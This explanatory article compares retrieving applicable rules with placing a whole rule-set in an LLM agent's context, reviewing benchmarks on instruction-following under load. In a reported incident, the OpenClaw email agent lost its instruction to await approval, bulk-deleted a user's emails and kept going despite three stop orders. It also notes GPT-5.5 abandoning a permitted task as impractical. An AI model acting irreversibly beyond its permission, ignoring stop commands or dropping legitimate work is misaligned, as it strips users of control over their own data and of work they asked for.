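# Retrieving the applicable rule or placing the whole rule-set in context: how each keeps a language model compliant

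## The two designs and what following a rule involves

Organisations that deploy a language model often give it written rules, such as a bank's procedures for its chat assistant or a software team's conventions for its coding assistant. All the rules in one deployment make up its rule-set. A developer can include the whole rule-set in the text the model reads from the start, which is full-context prompting, or use rule retrieval, in which some mechanism selects the rules that seem relevant and the model reads only those. Having the right rule in context is only part of compliance under either design, and the two tend to fail at different points.

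### A lost bank card

Shi, Zytek and colleagues built τ-Banking, a simulated bank, to test chat assistants (*τ-Knowledge*, 2026). In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze one of the bank cards in it. Freezing is reversible, but the bank's policies for that card, together with the transaction history, require the assistant to cancel it instead. The bank's rules are in a set of 698 short documents that also contains interest rates, fee tables and product descriptions.

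The assistant is an agent, a language model that can act as well as talk. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "freeze this card", that ordinary software carries out. A decision point is the moment just before a reply or action that a rule may govern. Here, it comes just before the freeze. The governing rule is the one that settles what the agent should do, in this case the policy that requires cancellation.

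When the model makes a decision, it works from the text in its context window, which has a maximum size measured in tokens. A token is a fragment of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. The system prompt comes first in the window and holds the developer's standing instructions. The conversation so far and the results of any tool calls follow it.

Under full-context prompting, the system prompt for the simulated bank contains some general instructions followed by all 698 documents, which Shi's team counts at about 195,000 tokens. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a public re-implementation of the test, gives a count of about 215,000 and warns that the setting requires a large context window. The cancellation policy is already in the window when the customer's message arrives, among documents on topics such as savings rates and referral bonuses.

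Under rule retrieval, the system prompt is a couple of pages long. It keeps the small set of rules that matter in almost every conversation permanently in context. For example, the agent must not invent policies, and before opening a customer's records it must check any two of the customer's date of birth, email, phone number and address. For everything else, the prompt instructs the model to search the bank's documents with a tool that returns ten at a time, and the model writes the query itself.

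Shi and colleagues reproduce a conversation about a lost wallet in which GPT-5.2 first searched for text about lost wallets and frozen debit cards, then froze both of the customer's debit cards. The agent looked up each account's tier only after the customer had given up on the wallet and asked for new cards. One of the accounts required a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering its replacement. That rule was already in the knowledge base, but it entered the context window only after the agent wrote a query that retrieved it.

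### How a search finds a rule

The selector is whatever selects the rules. It may be a search index, a second model, program code or the model itself. In the bank's case, it is an index that the model queries.

The oldest kind of index works by keywords. BM25, the standard formula, scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words and a correction for length. Embedding search compares meanings. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. Some systems add reranking, a slower second pass in which a model reads the query alongside each candidate and scores the fit. Shi and colleagues tried using a language model to score each document from 0 to 10, and they discarded everything below 5.

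The usual measure of a selector is recall@k, the share of governing rules that appear among the first k results. If three rules govern a case and two of them are in the top five, recall@5 is two thirds and the third rule is a miss. The opposite error is a false match, a rule that does not apply but reaches the model as if it did. Because recall@k counts only misses, a selector can always improve its score by returning more rules, though this also adds false matches.

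*Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early system, collected rules for chatbots in the form "if x, then y". Its selector searched only the "if" part, or trigger, which is the condition under which the rule applies. For each conversation, the selector had to rank ten candidate rules. BM25 reached a recall@3 of 30.8%, about what drawing three of the ten at random would give. An embedding model that the team had trained for the task reached 66.0%, and the best reranker reached 78.1%. The test was hard on BM25 because about half the candidates came from BM25's own top results, so they shared words with the conversation whether or not they applied. Matching words is still a weak way to find rules, though, because a trigger such as "the customer is in distress" describes a situation, and a distressed customer may not use any of those words.

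### From retrieved guidelines to whole rule-sets

DialGuide was attractive because developers could add, edit or delete a rule at any time without retraining the model. *Align on the Fly* (2023) applied the same idea to 957,778 rules. Nearly all were Chinese laws and regulations, and about 4,000 were moral rules from school textbooks, professional codes and a collection of social norms. An embedding search put the most similar rules into the prompt, which helped most of the 15 models tested on multiple-choice questions about law and morality.

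*Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes Guide-Align, a system in which a model also wrote the rules. GPT-3.5-turbo, a safety-trained model, wrote guidelines for about 153,000 questions, and removing near-duplicates left 33,000 guidelines. For each new input, a trained retriever fetched 20 of these and passed on six. On 939 requests that a responsible model should turn down, adding the guidelines raised the share of harmless responses from 94.4% to 97.9% for Vicuna, an open model without extra safety training, and from 97.6% to 99.7% for GPT-4. The full library would hardly have fit in the context windows of the time.

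Context windows then grew. A policy of a few pages had long fit in context by early 2026, when Shi and colleagues could append the bank's whole knowledge base to the system prompt of GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, so retrieval was optional for rule-sets of that size.

### τ-bench and pass^k

Much of the evidence about that choice comes from *τ-bench* and its successors. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, following a hidden script that gives the customer's identity and goals. The agent under test has the company's written policy as its system prompt, so this is full-context prompting. It also has tools to read and change a database of orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that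 the agent gave the customer any figures they needed. In one airline case, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel.

Success therefore depends on what the agent did and hardly at all on how it phrased things. This makes scoring easy and objective, but it can miss policy violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent still passes if it issues the correct return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

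Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has kept extending it. Its *𝜏³-Bench* describes a release that added the bank and corrected faulty tasks in the older domains, so early and recent scores are not strictly comparable. In 2024 the best model, gpt-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that frontier models now routinely score above 80% on those domains, but that the best score on the bank tasks is 37.4%.

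These are averages over single attempts, and a company that handles thousands of similar requests also needs to know whether the agent gets the same request right every time. For this Yao's team introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all of k independent trials, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

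pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 3/6 or 0.5, and pass^4 is zero. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where a test can pick out the good attempt afterwards. A bank cannot hold four conversations with a customer and keep the best one.

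On the retail tasks, gpt-4o fell from 61% on pass^1 to about 25% on pass^8. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the model got some tasks right nearly every time, and the rest only sometimes or almost never.

### Four steps that can each fail

To cancel the lost card, the model must have the policy in its context window. It must recognise that the trigger holds for this card and this transaction history, then apply the policy to the right card after any required checks. It must also keep following the rules throughout the conversation. If the customer asks for the new card again twenty messages later, the model must still enforce the 48-hour wait on a replacement.

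Full-context prompting almost guarantees that the applicable rule is available, as long as the rule-set fits in the context. If rule retrieval misses the rule, the model usually fails to comply, unless its common sense happens to agree with the missing rule. How often that happens depends on how arbitrary the rules are. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from gpt-4o's prompt, its score in the shop, where the rules are close to common sense, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. At the airline, where the baggage allowance depends on cabin and membership tier, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The effect was stronger in *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of computer and robot tasks that depend on a rule given to the agent. Without the rule, agents succeeded in 2.7–8.1% of the computer tasks, by lucky guesses, and in none of the robot tasks.

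With full-context prompting, the model must recognise the trigger for one governing rule among hundreds. Rule retrieval shortens the list, but the selector must then do part of this recognition, often before the relevant facts are known. In the lost-wallet transcript, the first search took place before the agent had looked at any account.

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition and application separately on 240 cases from fields such as tax, procurement and database administration. Each case involves about nine interlocking rules. In one arm, the agent had to name the rules a case needed and how they depended on one another. In another, it was given those rules (a gold condition) and had to work out the answer. The best of 11 models scored 62.5% on the first and 60.4% on the second. The closeness of the scores means little, because the first grades the rules and dependencies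 the agent named and the second grades its final answer.

Even when given the rules, GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the study, scored 86% on tax cases but only 25% on cases about the database system PostgreSQL, so a perfect selector would have left most of the PostgreSQL failures in place. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified cybersecurity rules well, scoring 73%, but scored only 43% when the rules were supplied.

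Applying a rule correctly is a separate problem, even when there is only one rule and the model clearly understands it. In *ICLWorld*, agents answered a multiple-choice question about the rule before they acted. On computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly 97.3% of the time but succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. On robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Some of the failures reflect a lack of skill, since a robot can drop an object for reasons unrelated to any rule. The percentages do not separate these failures from disregard of the rule.

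In a clearer case, from the shop, the policy allows only one exchange call and includes a warning to collect all the items first. Although gpt-4o had that warning in its prompt, it exchanged one item immediately and could not then exchange the second. Yao and colleagues attributed a quarter of the 36 agent failures they examined to wrong decisions of this kind.

Clutter in the context seems to be one reason models misapply rules. The failure analysis in *Aegis* (2025) found that models could apply a domain rule correctly in isolation, but did so less well when other information surrounded it. This is the best argument for rule retrieval at this step, though it weakens when rules interact. For example, the simulated bank automatically rejects a credit-limit increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that has retrieved only the dispute procedure can follow it exactly and still cause the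 customer's request for an increase to be rejected.

Models can also stop following a rule during a conversation, though rarely because they have forgotten it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then let the conversation drift for up to 12 turns. At each check they split the conversation into two copies, asking the model to restate the rule in one and making the next request in the other. In 88.6% of the failures the model could still state the rule it had just broken, and a longer context window does little to prevent failures of that kind.

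The failures were also spread unevenly across models. The published rates imply 79 failures in 875 answers, with 47 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and none from DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Conversation length made little difference, at least over 12 turns. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12.

Compliance seems to be worse in longer conversations with changing rules. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which runs to 50 turns, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last when constraints were added or changed at random points. Models also had more trouble with constraints that accumulated over time than with those they received all at once. This is a concern for rule retrieval because retrieved rules arrive piecemeal, although the constraints in these tests were a user's wishes, not a company's policy.

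However, a selector that runs at every decision point can put the governing rule back in front of the model just before it matters. This isn't assured when the agent does the searching itself. Shi and colleagues had to delete the oldest search results whenever a conversation outgrew the context window, and a policy found early on could be deleted with them, though this happened with only one model and in 1–3% of its runs. A more common problem is that the agent stops searching. In the bank tests, Sierra found that the strongest agents searched again whenever the customer brought up something new, while the weakest searched once at the start and relied on those results.

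## Placing the whole rule-set in context: how compliance falls with load

With full-context prompting, an agent can't fail by stopping its search too early, but the model has to keep track of the whole rule-set, and its compliance falls as the number of rules grows. How fast depends heavily on the model and the kind of rule. In one 2026 test, GPT-5.5 followed 99% of 5,000 rules. In another test, with only seven rules, it broke at least one of them in more than half of its answers.

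### Keyword rules, from 10 to 5,000

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced the IFScale test in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* A model writes a business report, and each rule requires it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The team gave 20 models between 10 and 500 such rules, in steps of 10, with five random draws of words at each step. A program searched the reports for the words. To stop models from just listing the words, the team rejected bare lists and incoherent reports and asked again.

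With 10 rules, every model included more than 90% of the required words. With 500 rules, the best model, gemini-2.5-pro, included 68.9%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. In threshold decay, a model stays almost perfect up to 150 rules or more and then drops. The clearest examples were two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In linear decay, accuracy falls at a steady rate. In exponential decay, typical of smaller models, accuracy falls mostly at the start and then levels off at 7–15%.

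| Model | Shape of decline | 10 rules | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemini-2.5-pro | threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| claude-3.5-haiku | exponential | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| llama-4-scout | exponential | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

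The "linear" label is loose, since gpt-4.1 lost very little before 100 rules.

As the number of rules grows, models mostly fail by leaving out required words, and less often by altering them slightly ("accountable" for "accountability"). At 500 rules, llama-4-scout dropped about 35 words for each one it altered. Omissions are harder for a checker to spot because they leave nothing in the text to notice. The models that coped best could also be slow. o3 took 26 seconds with 10 rules and 220 seconds with 250, a long time for a customer to wait in a chat.

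These scores are out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 then scored 99% up to 5,000 rules, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 rules and missed nearly half of them by 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 had fallen to about half at 5,000.

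Some failures were also of a new kind. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through its report and politely noted that the request was impractical. With more than 5,000 rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use its whole output allowance on reasoning and produce hardly any report.

Arize treats keyword rules as a proxy for rules in general and concludes that prompts with thousands of instructions are now workable, though it grants that the test only measures whether named items are included. This proxy makes compliance look easier than it is for rules in general, because a model can work through a list of words one at a time, and using one word rarely stops it from using the next.

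### From most of the rules to all of them

A model that keeps 99% of its rules sounds compliant, but an answer that breaks one rule out of 80 is still a violation. If a model keeps each of n rules with probability p, and the failures are independent, it keeps all of them with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

If a model follows each of 80 rules independently with probability p = 0.99, it follows all of them in about 45% of its answers. At p = 0.95, that falls to under 2%. To follow all 80 rules in 95% of its answers, the model would need p ≈ 0.9994, which means breaking each rule in roughly one answer in 1,600.

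The assumption that rules fail independently holds up fairly well. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. For each pair of rules, she computed how strongly failures were correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always coincide. The average was 0.067. Most of that correlation came from rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every rule about sentences.

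Older data also fit the formula. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rules at a time. Given ten, GPT-4o followed all of them in 21% of its answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) puts the rate for single rules in those same answers at 85%, from which the formula predicts 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. The 21% comes from a program that checked each rule. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead, the figure was 66%, so a team that uses a model as its judge can badly overestimate joint compliance.

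The formula is safer to apply to one model at a time, because it does not work on averages over many models. At eight rules, the 15 models Vasileva tested kept 41% of individual rules on average, from which the formula predicts perfect answers in less than 0.1% of attempts. The actual rate was 5.7%, probably because a few strong models supplied most of the perfect answers.

GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the 15 models. Over all the prompts, it kept 79.8% of individual rules, and 64.2% of its answers kept every rule. The same model included 99% of 5,000 keywords, so the number of rules is a poor guide to compliance unless one knows what they require. With each added rule, compliance with rules about structure, such as sentence counts, fell twice as much relative to its original rate as compliance with rules about words. Compliance fell most for rules the model had to monitor throughout an answer,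 and hardly at all for rules that required a single yes-or-no choice.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, went up to 160 rules with five models. Each had to write a short essay under five fixed rules (a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks) plus a varying number of words to include or avoid. The share of answers with no violation fell as follows:

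| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Each cell covers 160 answers, so at 80 rules the five models together produced four clean answers out of 800.

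Having more rules to break explains only part of this drop. Sonnet 5 also became less likely to keep each rule as more were added, even though the added rules about single words were easier than the five fixed ones. If failures were independent, its scores at 10, 20 and 40 rules would mean that it kept each rule 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5% of the time. At the 10-rule rate, about 60% of its answers should have kept all 80 rules, but none did.

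Some of that decline comes from the task itself and would affect a human writer too. An essay with a word limit gets harder to write with each additional word it is required to include. Kutomanov raises this objection to most such tests, citing an example from Harada's data on computer code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Such figures don't show how much of the drop is due to the model's limits and how much to rules that interfere with each other.

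### Active and dormant rules

A more important limit for someone with a real rule-set is that all of these tests make every rule active in every answer. In a bank or a software team, most rules don't apply to any one case. A customer who has lost a card, for example, doesn't trigger the rules on savings rates. The n in the formula is the number of rules that apply to the case, however long the rule-set is. The cases in RuleTrek involved about nine rules each. With nine active rules, p = 0.99 gives full compliance 91% of the time and p = 0.95 gives 63%. These losses matter, but they are much smaller than the losses with 80 active rules.

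Dormant rules cause different problems. They lengthen the input, the model has to find the active rules among them, and it may apply one it should have ignored. A prompt with 1,000 mostly irrelevant rules is therefore more a search problem than a load problem. Search and load need to be measured separately, but most published tests vary only the load.

The method in *Instruction Capacity* comes closer, because each rule applies only when its trigger word appears. Kutomanov gives the model a text of meaningless words and a list of rules, each of which says to replace one word with another. The model must copy the text with the replacements made. No replacement affects any other, and a program can work out the one correct answer in advance. Each occurrence of a listed word counts as a separate trial, and the program records its position in the text and which rule on the list applied to it.

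From these trials Kutomanov estimates how the probability of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text, the place in the text, the rule's place in the list and the share of words that need replacing. The instruction capacity is the number of rules N at which that probability falls to a chosen level while the other loads stay fixed. For a level of 95%, one solves

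probability of a correct replacement (N rules, other loads fixed) = 0.95

for N, and the method attaches a margin of error to the result.

The capacity was about 37–38 rules, but about half that, 18–19, when every word in the text needed replacing. The same list was therefore harder to follow when more of its rules applied, which is some direct evidence that rules that apply add more load than rules that don't.

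These numbers come from 642,430 trials, but all of them used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Even for that model, the numbers don't carry over to other tasks. On IFScale, it included 94% of the words with 10 rules and only 65.6% with 50. 95% per replacement is also a low standard, since at that rate a text with 80 replacements would be fully correct less than 2% of the time. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to express the load of any prompt in standard units, but there is not yet a way to convert a bank's card policy into an equivalent number of word replacements, which this would require.

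Indirect evidence suggests that the number of rules may do more damage than the amount of text. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) had 16 models do an easy task on many items at once, such as counting the positive reviews in a batch. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time. Accuracy fell slightly at 20–100 items and dropped below 20% at 2,000, and the number of items affected it more than the length of the text did.

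Checking hundreds of triggers against one case is similar to judging many reviews to get a count, so cutting the number of rules should help more than tightening their wording. The analogy is imperfect because one misjudged review makes the count wrong, while misjudging a rule that doesn't apply to the case often does no harm.

### Position in the prompt and length of the input

A rule's position in a long list affects how well a model follows it. For each report, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by that in the first third. The ratio was low for short lists, peaked at around 150–200 rules, and settled between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models beyond 300. With 100 rules, gpt-4.1-mini made 3.4 times as many errors in the last third as in the first. The bias seems to appear when a model starts to make more errors and to fade once it fails throughout the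 list. GPT-4o mini also followed later rules less well in Kutomanov's test.

Short lists show no such pattern. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested for the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input, and found no consistent link between a rule's position and compliance in lists of up to ten rules. Vasileva found almost no link with up to 12. Putting the most important rules first therefore makes sense in a list of 150 but probably doesn't help in a list of ten. Arize published no figures on order for the 2026 models, whose critical range is presumably much higher.

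Eliav also compared putting the rules in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message, and got opposite results from different models. At 160 rules, moving the list to the user's message raised the share of rules kept by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Layout made little difference, except that at 80 rules Gemini Flash's share was 10.7 points lower with running prose and 15.0 points lower with a table than with plain text. In many of those answers, it printed a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of the essay. Developers can find such problems only by testing the model they plan to use.

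To test the effect of input length, Eliav invented an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures and asked the models for single facts from it. The models were nearly perfect up to the 64,000-token setting. The setting closest in size to the rule-set of Shi's simulated bank ran from 187,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on layout. At that size, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 85–97% of the facts and Gemini Flash 90–95%. At twice that size, Sonnet 5 recalled 67–87%. In many of its errors, it said it had too little information, although the fact was in the context window. A bank's agent that made this error would tell a customer that the bank had no policy on the matter.

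Looking up a rule is usually harder than this, because Eliav's questions named the star system or guild they were about, whereas a customer's message may share no words with the rule's trigger. Kutomanov reviews an earlier test, NoLiMa, that removed the words shared by question and answer. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of its 13 models scored less than half their short-input accuracy, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Those models are old, but recognising a matching situation is likely to remain harder than finding a matching word, so the encyclopedia scores are best read as an upper limit for rules.

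### Long conversations

A conversation adds text after the rules, and often more rules as well. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, using chats about images that lasted up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user added up to six rules on the form of the answers, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, and each rule applied until the end of the chat. The average share of rules followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Both the number of rules and the amount of text had grown by then, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

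In another comparison in the study, Epstein and colleagues repeated all the rules at the end of the input and changed nothing else. Compliance rose by 22.3 points on average, from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The number of rules was the same and the input was slightly longer, so the gain must come from having the rules together and close to the answer. With the rules in one place, Claude followed nearly all of them, but Gemini still broke a quarter, so the load itself was also a problem for Gemini. This result is the main reason to think of reminders as a remedy.

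*SEQUOR* tests newer models over longer conversations, of 50 turns. With a single rule given at the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given together, and by 63% when the three rules were added one by one. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then declined faster than before. This result, like the one from repeating the rules in MMMT-IF, suggests that distance from the rule causes much of the decline.

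The averages understate how well a company could do by choosing among current models, because most of the 11 models were open-weight and some were very small. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single or replaced rule, but 25% with three rules at once and 40% when they accumulated.

The measurements also depend on an imperfect grader, a language model that rejected 11.5% of the compliant answers in a check on known cases. A constant error rate would lower the score at every turn equally, so it would not create a decline. But Kutomanov points out that the data cannot show whether the grader made more errors as the conversations got longer.

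Neither benchmark shows a sudden collapse in compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces the idea of a collapse between turns 5 and 20 to an illustrative example in the blog literature.

### How rules drop out of the context

In the failures so far, the rule was usually still in the context window, but in a long enough session it may not be. When the text outgrows the window, the software that runs the agent has to make room, which it can do by truncation or compaction. Truncation deletes the oldest text, so a rule from the first turn would be among the first things deleted. SEQUOR's test software truncated conversations when they became too long for a model.

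Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, usually written by a language model, and the agent continues from there. A rule survives only if the summary includes it and preserves its force. Dormant rules are easy to lose because the recent conversation hasn't touched on them. For example, a summary could reduce "Suggest deletions but wait for my approval" to "the user wants the inbox cleaned up". The agent then has no sign that anything is missing. This differs from the failures that Zhu and Yuan studied, in which models could mostly still state the rule they had broken.

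Truncation and compaction normally don't affect the developer's system prompt, because the software sends it again in full with each call to the model. This gives full-context prompting an advantage over rules that arrive during the session, whether from a user or from a search. Once a retrieved rule has been truncated or compacted away, it comes back only if the selector finds it again.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but not to act until she told it to. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that this had worked well on a small trial inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails in bulk. She could not stop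 it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Ahmed (2026) reports in Fortune that she called it a "rookie mistake".

Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* gives the likely mechanism. The instruction was part of the chat and shared a context window with the contents of the inbox. When the inbox filled the window, the software compressed everything in it. The trial used a small inbox that never filled the window, so it could not have revealed the problem.

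The explanation rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the deletions as reported. Yue was not certain of the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain the whole episode. The screenshot on Willison's weblog shows three orders to stop within about two minutes, all sent after the instruction that went missing, but the agent continued despite them.

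## Checking which rules apply: the ways to build a selector

If compaction did remove Yue's instruction, nothing in her setup could restore it. A selector could have, provided it ran without the agent having to call it. Some developers leave the lookup to the acting model, which brings its own problems, but a search index, a second model or program code can run automatically.

### Similarity search

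To set up an embedding search, the developer splits the policy into passages and indexes them. During a conversation, software turns some of the recent text into a query and puts the k closest passages into the prompt. If the query is only the customer's last message, and that message is "yes, go ahead", it contains almost nothing to match against the policy.

How to split the policy is a harder question. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) compared 21 search set-ups on the German Civil Code, which shares features that make company policies awkward to split, such as exceptions, definitions and cross-references. The software embeds a question, finds the 100 closest passages, uses their scores to rank the sections they came from, and returns the top ten sections. The 525 test questions are in everyday language. In one, a tenant has moved out, the building has a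 new owner, and she wants to know how long she has to claim her deposit. The answer needs one section on rent deposits and another on time limits for claims.

Splitting the code where its writers had already divided it worked well. Subsections gave the best recall@10, at 0.47, and whole sections came close at 0.46. Fixed-length windows, which often cut a sentence in half, and passages whose boundaries a language model had chosen were among the worst. The index built with the language model took at least nine hours, compared with 51 seconds for whole sections.

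One of the model's boundaries fell between two sentences of Section 112. The first lets a minor run a business, with permission from a legal representative and the family court, and make the contracts the business needs. The second excludes contracts for which the representative would need the court's approval. An agent that received only the first passage would conclude that the minor could make those contracts too.

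Prior and colleagues avoid this harm because their software searches small passages but returns the whole section. That is a sensible default for a company policy too, although each result contains more text. It also means their recall figures don't measure what happens when an agent gets only the passage.

Returning the whole section doesn't help when the rule depends on text elsewhere. A rule about a "consumer" in the German code relies on the definition in section 13 without mentioning it. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a set of legal search tests, includes a Polish provision on the fire service, split at line breaks. One line grants the power to decide personnel matters, an earlier line identifies who holds it, and that earlier line refers to another article to identify the unit that person heads.

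In tests on Thai financial law, *StrucChunk* (2026) found that 29.6% of 3,730 questions needed a section longer than the passage limit, so even a perfect search would have failed on them. Adding the text of cross-referenced provisions before indexing raised the hit rate in the top five results by 2.3% for questions that depended on a cross-reference, and lowered it by 1.8% for the rest. Only about a third of the questions depended on one, so the change probably lowered the overall hit rate slightly. Fetching the referenced rules after the search may work better than adding their text to the index.

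Similarity search is very fast. On the German code, searching the index took between 2 and 16 milliseconds, excluding the time to embed the question. But an embedding captures what a text is about much better than whether a condition holds. "My order has shipped" and "my order hasn't shipped" will retrieve much the same rules, though a rule may apply to only one of them. The search also returns k passages even when no rule applies, unless the developer adds a cut-off.

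### A model that scores every trigger

A language model can read the trigger and the conversation together and judge whether the condition holds. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, describe a selector of this kind in Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-service agents. Developers write each rule, which Parlant calls a guideline, in the form "when X, then Y". Before the agent replies, a component called the guideline proposer receives

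- the conversation so far, including tool results,
- a description of the agent's role and a glossary of the company's terms,
- the results of any tools the agent has just used, and
- all the guidelines.

It gives each guideline a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly it applies. Guidelines that score 6 or more become active and go to the model that writes the reply. The scores go with them, to help that model settle conflicts between guidelines.

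Karov's team found that checking a guideline's condition was not enough. In their example, an agent has two guidelines for when a customer is ordering a pizza. One is to offer a two-for-one special, and the other is never to recommend pineapple. Their shared condition stays true until the order is complete, so a selector that checked only conditions would keep both guidelines active, and the agent would offer the special in every message.

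The guideline proposer handles this by checking up to four things about each guideline: whether the condition holds now, whether the action is one-time or continuous, whether the agent has already done it if it is one-time, and, if so, whether the condition has since become false and then true again. Prohibitions such as the pineapple rule count as continuous, so they stay active as long as the condition holds. The rule about the special applies again only if the customer finishes one order and starts another.

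When a guideline has several actions, the prompt tells the model to treat it as fully carried out even if the agent has done only part of it. The model must also say whether the missing part was cosmetic or functional. A developer whose rule has two steps that both matter would be safer writing two guidelines.

The paper's main proposal concerns how the model should reason before it gives a score. An attentive reasoning query is a fixed question that the model must answer in a structured form. For each guideline, the model copies out the condition, explains whether it holds, says whether the agent has already acted on it, and only then gives the score. The team compared this with free-form reasoning and with no reasoning at all, using GPT-4o throughout and running every test five times:

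| Reasoning before the answer | Selector picked exactly the right guidelines | Whole agent met the test's criteria | Average output of the selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.4% | 85.3% | 48 tokens |
| Free-form | 80.9% | 87.8% | 405 tokens |
| Fixed questions | 84.2% | 92.2% | 289 tokens |

Scoring is strict, since one extra or missing guideline fails the test, but even allowing for that, the best selector chose a wrong set about one time in six. Some reasoning clearly helps, but the advantage of fixed questions over free-form reasoning is much less certain, because there were only 22 selector scenarios and the gap was about four runs out of 110. Karov and colleagues, who work for the company behind Parlant, also say that future tests should use scenarios that weren't used to develop the method.

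Each of the agent's tools belongs to at least one guideline, and the agent can use a tool only while such a guideline is active. If the guideline proposer misses a guideline that applies, the agent can therefore lose a tool as well as an instruction. The proposer, instead of the acting model, has to read the whole rule-set at every turn. Its much narrower job should make this easier, but the compute it needs still grows with the number of rules, as does the amount it has to write when it answers the fixed questions.

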